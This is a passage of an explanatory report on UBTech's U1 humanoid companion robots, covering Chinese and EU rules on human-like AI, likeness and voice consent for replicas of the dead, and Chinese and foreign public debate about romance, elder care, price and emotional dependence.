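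The CAC almost reversed its position on age. The draft would have allowed a child to have a virtual companion with a guardian's consent, but would have barred an older person from having a virtual son. The current rules allow older people to have a virtual son but bar children from having a virtual father, even if both parents agree.

The CAC may have dropped the ban because it was too broad. It would have applied to a healthy 65-year-old who wanted to hear her late husband's voice as well as to someone with dementia who believed their late husband was still alive. The final text also encourages companionship services for older people. The general rules on dependence and manipulation still apply to replicas, but UBTech now has to judge for itself whether a customer is likely to be harmed.

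Dong and Wang criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable users only by age. A 50-year-old mother who has just lost her only child gets no special protection, although she may be at greater risk than a contented 80-year-old. They suggest assessing users before they start a customised companion and again if their behaviour changes. Based on the results, providers would normally limit certain functions instead of excluding the person. This would help some bereaved buyers, but UBTech would have to collect information about their mental health, and an automated assessment could easily mistake ordinary grief for illness.

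### Consent to copy a person

China's Civil Code protects a person's portrait, which it defines as a recognisable external image in a medium such as film, painting or sculpture. A silicone head modelled on a real person fits that definition. Article 1019 forbids making or using a portrait without the person's consent, with some exceptions, and Article 1023 gives the voice similar protection.

Owning a recording does not give someone the right to clone the voice in it. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose audiobook recordings were used to make a text-to-speech product. The company that owned the recordings had permitted their use, but the court found that this did not count as her consent to an AI copy of her voice.

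A company may also be liable for likenesses that its customers supply. 何军 and colleagues, in an article on virtual humans and personality rights, discuss a model case that the Supreme People's Court published in 2022. Users of an app had created AI companions with a celebrity's name and pictures, and the court held the company liable because it had designed the app to encourage this. UBTech would probably be responsible for a replica's face even if a family supplied all the photographs.

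UBTech needs a living person's own permission to use their likeness. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires separate consent to process sensitive data such as a faceprint, so agreeing to a long list of terms is not enough. People can withdraw this consent later. UBTech could then delete the digital model and the voice, but it would also have to recover or replace the silicone face.

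The CAC has proposed more detailed rules for on-screen "digital humans". Tang (2026) reports in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* that the April draft defines them as figures in non-physical environments, which seems to exclude the U1's body. According to 段 and colleagues, the draft includes rules on using the likeness of the dead and requires companies to delete a digital human when the person withdraws consent. If UBTech's phone app showed a moving image of the replica, that image could fall under these rules even if the robot did not.

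### A widow's request

Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks UBTech for a U1 with the face and voice of her husband, who died last year. He left no instructions. His mother and the couple's adult son are still alive.

The husband can no longer consent, and his wife does not inherit his right to consent because the Civil Code does not allow personality rights to be inherited. Article 994 lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take legal action if someone violates the person's name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. The list does not mention voice, but it is open-ended, so a court would probably include voice.

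The widow, the son and the mother have equal standing under this article. It establishes who may sue but not who may authorise a copy, so the widow's signature alone is a weak basis for making one. UBTech would be much safer with written permission from all three. If the son refused, he could argue that his father never agreed to the copy and that a company was making money from his father's face. The widow could reply that a faithful likeness in her own home does her husband no harm. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

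She also needs material for the robot's conversation. Under Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law, close relatives may view, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. She could therefore ask a messaging company for her husband's chats. But those chats also contain private messages from his sister, who is alive and has her own rights. The article also does not expressly allow relatives to have a company train a model on the data.

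The son has the same rights under Article 49 and could ask UBTech to delete his father's data. The law does not rank the relatives, so it is unclear what happens if the widow wants UBTech to keep the data. Her private use of the photographs is less of a problem because the law exempts people who handle personal data for family purposes, though this exemption does not cover UBTech.

If the family agreed and UBTech made the robot, the measures on human-like AI would still apply. The replica would have to make clear that it was AI, perhaps in the husband's voice. It could not speak to a visiting six-year-old grandchild as Grandpa, because the measures bar virtual relatives for minors. Switching to the standard U1 voice would help, but the robot would still have the husband's face.

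An agreement signed by the husband before he died would resolve most of these difficulties. It could specify which recordings UBTech may use, who may talk to the replica and when the company must switch it off. A written refusal from him would be just as useful to a son who objected.

Article 185 of the Civil Code and a 2018 law on heroes and martyrs treat some violations of an officially recognised martyr's portrait or reputation as harm to the public interest, and prosecutors can sue. If the replica of a dead firefighter recognised as a martyr made offensive remarks, prosecutors as well as his parents might have a claim against UBTech.

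### Standards for humanoids

In early 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a standards system for humanoid robots, covering areas from components to safety and ethics. It is a plan for which standards China needs, so a robot cannot pass or fail it. In early July the Robot Branch of the China Machinery Industry Federation issued a voluntary proposal calling for ethical limits. Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal* (2026) reports that the proposal was a response to the launches of "super-bionic" humanoids.

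On 2 December the ministry proposed a mandatory standard on ethical design, with comments open until 9 December. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) reports that a humanoid would have to identify itself as a machine for as long as it was on. Manufacturers could not design robots to encourage emotional dependence, and would have to provide a single control to turn off the emotional mode. Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026) adds that robots would need tamper-proof IDs, which could help investigators trace a robot after an accident or after someone's face was illegally copied.

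This standard would affect the U1 more directly than the July measures because it applies specifically to humanoid robots. An owner who turned off a U1 Pro's emotional mode would have an expensive human-faced robot that only answered questions. A replica that constantly identified itself as a machine might also be less comforting, although that is the purpose of the rule.

Reports differ on which physical contact would require consent. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that users would have to agree in advance to intimate contact, while Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026) describes a consent requirement for any physical contact the robot initiates. Slashdot's version would cover a hug from the U1 Ultra.

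UBTech helped draft the standard with Unitree and AgiBot. It makes sense to consult manufacturers because they know what their machines can do, but they also have an interest in rules their products already meet. The standard's effect will depend on how the final text defines "excessive emotional companionship". UBTech sells companionship, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a narrow definition.

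### Certification in Europe

UBTech plans to seek overseas certification in 2027. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. UBTech could not safely rely on that exception for a robot it designs to look human. The Act also requires that people be told when a system uses their face or voice to infer their emotions.

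That kind of emotion recognition is on the Act's high-risk list. UBTech would have to manage risks, document its training data, provide for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. It could no longer advertise "over 90%" without records to support the figure. The definition covers emotions inferred from biometric data, so a U1 that relied only on the owner's words might avoid this category. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify all AI companions as high-risk, which would include such a U1.

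The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Employers are already banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home that uses a U1 to analyse residents' emotions would therefore need to stop it from analysing the nurses' emotions.

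Certification also involves laws on the robot's body and software. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers hazards from moving parts. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to fix security faults for at least five years in most cases. That would protect European owners for longer than the advance notice China requires when a service ends, although UBTech could still shut down the large model behind the robot's conversation. Italy's data protection authority has fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika 5 million euros, about 200 times the maximum fine under China's measures.

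## Public reaction in China and abroad

Under China's new rules, a companion service must not aim to replace its users' social contact. Two weeks before the rules took effect, UBTech launched the U1 at an event with the theme "Love is eternal". Michael Tam said the robot could accompany its owner for a lifetime in "an endless love", according to AFP's *AI love you?*. He also said it would "never betray you" and would "love you unconditionally", which AFP quoted again in *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026). UBTech had already announced the UWORLD brand on 20 May, a date that Chinese couples celebrate because 5-2-0 sounds like "I love you", as 阿尔法工场 (2026) noted in *优必选打起“感情牌”，赛博情感陪伴是一门好生意吗？*.

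The robot deserves little credit for staying with its owner, because it cannot leave. Most people would also consider it a betrayal if the robot shared a secret, and whether it does depends on UBTech, which supplies the robot's software and plans to earn money from its recommendations.

### Adults only, but not a partner

UBTech restricts the U1 to adult buyers and users. Many people took this as a hint about sex, but it is weak evidence of any sexual function. Kenney (2026), in *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale*, wrote that the rule "raises some eyebrows". Dao Insights' *Chinese company launches emotional companion robot amid humanoid robotics boom* joked that buyers could customise the robot down to the details that made it unsuitable for minors. However, UBTech's JD.com shop offered only custom hair, clothes and make-up. The restriction also has a more ordinary explanation,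 because the government published its ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors in April, before pre-sales opened.

The robots' looks added to the suspicion. UBTech named the male character Lingye (凌夜) and dressed him in a black suit and gold-rimmed glasses. At the launch, Tam said Lingye had to have a hard, clear jawline, while the female character, Xiaoyou (小优), followed "Eastern" ideals of beauty. 艾凌馨 quotes a company requirement that the designers consider the woman's waist-to-hip ratio and give the man visible abdominal muscles. 顾 asked why a robot for older people and psychological support had to be so good-looking. Both characters look decades younger than retired people, though retired people may like attractive faces as much as anyone.

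James Zhou has been less clear than his company about romance. In a January interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said people might one day date robots. Asked whether he was making a toy or a sex robot, he replied he did not want to make "merely" a sex robot. 罗镇昊 (2026), in *靠“硅胶娃娃”破圈，优必选急了？*, took this to mean that sex was part of the plan. The Chinese wording allows that reading, but Zhou may only have been rejecting the label. According to Dao Insights, Zhou said that the next generation may fall in love with humanoids in 10 or 20 years, and that UBTech's goal is a companion for conversation and shared experiences.

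On 6 July the company told reporters that the U1 was "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner", according to 澎湃新闻's *跌超10%，优必选回应仿生机器人伦理争议* (2026). The trade site RFID世界网, in *优必选回应仿生机器人伦理与续航问题* (2026), adds that UBTech denied any function or design related to sexual services. No report from the launch describes such a function. But the company promises endless love, so it is understandable that people think it is selling a romantic partner.

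### Who was speaking

No one appears to have polled a representative sample of Chinese people about the U1. The evidence is mostly posts selected by journalists, comments on a live stream, and opinion columns. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quotes three social-media users, two in favour and one against. It does not identify any of them as an older person living alone, a group UBTech often mentions.

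RFID世界网 reports that the most popular trending topic was the battery life of the 990,000-yuan robot, followed by whether robots would replace human partners. Trending lists roughly reflect what caught people's attention, including what they mocked, but don't measure how many people approve of the product.

### Company without conflict

One user of the social media platform Xiaohongshu told her readers she would gladly buy a U1 if it could support her emotionally, remind her to take medicine and call emergency services when she was ill. She thought a companion she could trust to stay would justify the cost. She wanted someone dependable more than a perfect lover, which is reasonable for a person whose relatives live far away or who has been hurt before. A watch can already call an ambulance, but it offers little companionship.

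艾凌馨 gives a broader reason for the demand. A lasting relationship takes time and energy and brings arguments and the risk of rejection, and China's cities and internet have made one harder to form. AI responds immediately, but she thinks it is a poor substitute because the user gets only a feeling of being understood. Drawing on the philosopher Liu Yuedi's idea of a paradox in emotional AI, she concludes that the more successfully a machine simulates feeling, the further it moves from real feeling. That may be true of the machine, but the comfort could still be worth having, since people also take comfort from novels and prayer without getting a reply.

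The objection about habits is more serious. Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, told 顾 that people who form close relationships with companion robots may come to see obedience as the ideal. They would avoid quarrels but lose the chance to grow by working through them. A user on the social media site Weibo, quoted by Global Times, made a similar point, saying that people would spend money on an "endlessly gentle and compliant" companion but are ready to leave a human partner at the first sign of friction.

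艾凌馨 says a U1 will not leave, resist or make demands, however its owner treats it. She fears that people who get used to such control at home will find it harder to negotiate with an equal. She also points out that there are no agreed rules for this situation, such as what would count as abusing or betraying a robot.

Bai said that pets and plants can give steady emotional support, so a companion need not look human. His example suggests a partial answer to the critics, since dogs are also loyal and forgiving, and few people think that owning one ruins a marriage. But a dog needs walks even in the rain and may bite someone who mistreats it, while the U1 needs only electricity. UBTech could make the robot a little more like a dog by having it object to insults or end a conversation. The trials of chatbots slightly support the critics, as users of an agreeable chatbot enjoyed time with other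 people a little less.

### Marriage and birth rates

Zhou himself raised the subject of birth rates at the launch. According to 阿尔法工场, he spent almost an hour on his vision for humanoids, including their effect on fertility and on international rivalry, but the outlet does not report what effect he expected. The U1 can't do laundry, so it doesn't fit the case an optimist could make that robots will free couples from housework and care and leave them more time for children.

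The opposite worry is that a pleasing robot will make people less willing to marry. This worry has an obvious audience in China, where 艾凌馨 counts more than 280 million single adults. But annual marriage registrations fell from about 13.5 million in 2013 to 6.1 million in 2024, before the U1 existed. Even if UBTech delivers 2,000 robots this year and each one prevents a marriage, the loss would be 0.03% of the 2024 total.

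The concern makes more sense for companion AI as a whole. A chatbot on a phone costs little or nothing, so it could affect many more people than a robot priced like a car. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow single people for years and compare those who took up AI companions with similar people who did not. It is also hard to tell whether AI companions lead people to give up on dating, because some may give up before they turn to a machine.

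### The robot boyfriend

The male U1 attracted much of the humour. The newspaper 每日经济新闻 used the phrase "robot boyfriend" in a June headline, and web users called the male and female models an otome-game hero and a female idol come to life. *99万机器人伴侣续航撑不过一晚引热议*, published after the launch by the technology site 快科技 (2026), reported jokes that a companion costing almost a million yuan could not last the night. The joke suits the male model better, and only the male Ultra costs 990,000 yuan. UBTech has not said that the male model's higher price reflects what women will pay.

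Women who play otome games have different wishes from the Xiaohongshu user. Some anime and game fans interviewed in gmt8press' *"Robot companions" have been presold 3,800 units in 10 days* (2026) predicted that a robot would sell out if it cost around 100,000 yuan and came with familiar characters. The Lite is close to that price but has no legs. The article includes only a handful of interviews, too few to show what most fans want.

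Critics of the female robot can draw on the work of the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who helped start a campaign against sex robots in Britain in 2015 and argued that such machines encourage men to treat women as objects. The U1 is not sold as a sex robot, but a woman-shaped product that always obeys could have some of the same effect. A defender could reply that UBTech idealises men just as much, and that film stars and romantic novels have long done the same. These do not contradict their admirers either, but owners can also pose the robot's limbs.

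### Older parents

UBTech says its robots provide elder care and company for relatives and friends, and that the state encourages these uses. The strongest case for giving one to an older person is practical, since a robot can be in her flat at three in the morning when a daughter who works in another city can't. If the mother can talk to it and it reminds her to take her pills, the daughter has not neglected her by buying it.

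An adult child might phone a parent less often once she thinks the robot is looking after things. Many people in China regard caring for parents as a duty of their children, and since 2013 the law on older people's rights has required relatives who live apart to visit or keep in touch often. A robot cannot fulfil that duty for them. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots in elder care would probably reduce the human contact that older people need, and that feeling cared for by a machine involves a delusion. The argument about delusion is weaker for someone who knows what the robot is and enjoys it anyway.

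李焱婕 (2026) warned in *情感陪伴机器人*, a commentary for Hunan's state news site 华声在线, that older people and children are especially likely to become too attached to companion robots. She wanted companies to learn to follow rules before they built robots that "understand you". Her article was otherwise friendly to the industry and praised Hunan's robot makers. Nobody in the coverage seems to have asked older people living alone what they wanted, so the argument about parents has mostly left out their views.

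### Price and usefulness

Many complaints were about the robot's price, abilities and appearance. 看看新闻 asked in *17万买聊天机器人？* (2026) whether anyone would spend almost 170,000 yuan on a companion that could not walk or do housework. Some viewers called the robots on stage 货不对板 (the goods did not match the pictures). One live-stream viewer wrote that the robot looked like a person from a distance but like a machine up close.

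UBTech's promotional images had raised expectations. Kenney reports that the company's demonstrations used AI-generated scenes, including one of a female robot playing on a beach with her owner, although a U1 Pro would have to be carried there. At the launch, human models walked among the robots. 罗镇昊 writes that spectators admired how well some of the apparent robots walked, then discovered that they were human.

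Buyers have limited protection if they feel misled. Chinese law normally lets people return goods bought online within seven days without giving a reason, but UBTech's JD.com shop told Gu that this right would not apply once a U1 had shipped, because the robot is a custom product. The law does exempt goods made to a customer's order, but it is doubtful that this covers a robot with one of UBTech's standard faces. The company may be able to use another exemption if buyers accept the no-return condition when they pay.

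Zhou told the audience that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan was not too much for a robot that did chores, kept its owner company and looked good. The U1 does not do chores. In Tam's example, the robot would offer to adjust the air conditioning or play soothing music when its owner came home late from work. 罗镇昊 objected that many household devices could already do this. But those devices usually wait for an instruction, so the robot would add something if it judged the moment well.

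Supporters saw the U1 as an early version of something better. 数读社's title compares it to the 大哥大, the brick-sized mobile phone of the 1980s, and he considers the attempt worthwhile whether or not it succeeds. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the first mobile phones were expensive and heavy but could make calls from the start. One Weibo user quoted by Global Times said that personal robots able to "perform tangible tasks" might already be here. That enthusiasm seems to be for robots in general, since the U1 performs almost no such tasks.

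Zhou also annoyed people who had no interest in buying a U1. He urged workers to cherish their last days as 牛马, or "beasts of burden", a common nickname for overworked employees. He added that people in their twenties who feel tired now might want a job in 20 years and find robots doing all the work. Evin (2026), in *珍惜作为“牛马”的最后光阴？优必选，抛出了一个公关“核弹”*, called the remark a public-relations disaster. He thought Zhou had meant to boast about progress, and recalled a March interview in which Zhou made the more reassuring prediction that robots would fill unpleasant jobs and leave people free for art and philosophy.

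### Reaction abroad

English-language writers were more likely to describe their own unease. Tom's Guide columnist Elton Jones wrote that he would never want such a robot around him every day. He and Ulanoff at TechRadar both objected most strongly to copies of loved ones. Kenney focused on the price and the strange demonstrations. Before the launch, eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Opens Preorders for Lifelike Humanoid Robot Companions* raised the question of how a human-sized machine would behave around children, older people and pets.

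Other foreign coverage went beyond the U1's creepiness, and several outlets treated the robot as a story about China or its robot industry. *Ubtech's U1 companion robots test whether China is ready for AI intimacy* (Li, 2026) presented it as a test of the Chinese market. Dao Insights began with jokes about "automated love" and went on to discuss China's lead in humanoids. Chang described the launch as part of a wider move from factories to consumers. AFP reported the sales pitch about loneliness, and Open Magazine asked whether robots could replace human company.

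These reports covered marriage, birth rates and duties to parents much less than the Chinese debate did. Chinese writers also discussed replicas and stiff faces, so the difference is one of degree. It may reflect who was writing as much as national culture. Reviewers at American consumer-technology sites are expected to give a personal verdict, and most worked from videos and a press release that announced the replicas. Chinese reporters could visit the launch, and their readers could order the robot that evening.

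General surveys also suggest that attitudes differ. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The poll's Chinese sample was more urban and educated than China's population, and the question did not mention companions. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of people in the European Union wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and disabled people, though opinion may have changed a lot since then.

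### UBTech's replies

凤凰网科技 saw UBTech's ethics committee and the 100 donated robots as attempts to head off controversy. 顾 was less impressed, because the company announced the committee on launch day and had started recruiting outside experts only a week earlier. Tam told 罗 that UBTech had been building its ethics system since 2023. Both accounts can be true if the company had older internal procedures and set up the public committee in a hurry. Yan Jianguo, the lawyer UBTech chose to lead its legal advisers, admitted that regulating humanoids was new to him and his colleagues too.

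The table sets the company's main replies beside what they leave unanswered.

| Criticism | UBTech's reply | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The battery will not last a night | Two to four hours is normal for full-size humanoids | The Lite and Pro do not walk, so they are a different case |
| 990,000 yuan is too expensive | The Lite and Pro are for households; the Ultra is mainly for businesses | The Lite still costs almost three years' average income |
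| It replaces a human partner | It provides emotional companionship and is not a partner | UBTech's launch promised endless love |
| It threatens privacy | Engineers train its expressions on simulated people | The cloud model still needs some of the owner's data |
| Its ethics need oversight | A committee and outside experts review products | UBTech appoints the experts |

The reply about price is fair, though limited, since many of the jokes were about a machine that UBTech did not expect families to buy. The reply about partners is harder to accept because the critics got their idea of the product from UBTech's own marketing.

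Industry pressure may have influenced the change of tone. On 4 July, two industry bodies asked makers of companion humanoids to apply ethical standards throughout their work, including in advertising, as 第一财经 (2026) reported in *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展 两协会联合倡议*. RFID世界网 gives a stronger version, in which the bodies oppose suggestive marketing and claims that the robots can replace human contact, but the state broadcaster's summary contains neither point. UBTech endorsed the appeal the same day and issued its denial about partners two days later. Its shares fell 10% on 6 July, but they had swung widely since the launch, so the controversy may not explain the fall.

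### After deliveries began

By late September, most news about the U1 was about whether UBTech could supply it. 每日经济新闻, for example, reported on conflicting delivery claims. Later coverage dealt with factory yields, car dealers and falling shares. The worry about dependence returned in December with the proposed ethics standard for humanoids.

The arguments about love and loneliness do not seem to have changed much, probably because we have not heard from people who have lived with a U1. The first robots went to businesses, and people who meet one at a reception desk can tell us little about living with it. Someone who had owned a U1 for a few months could say whether it made other people seem more tiresome, or whether they had stopped using it.
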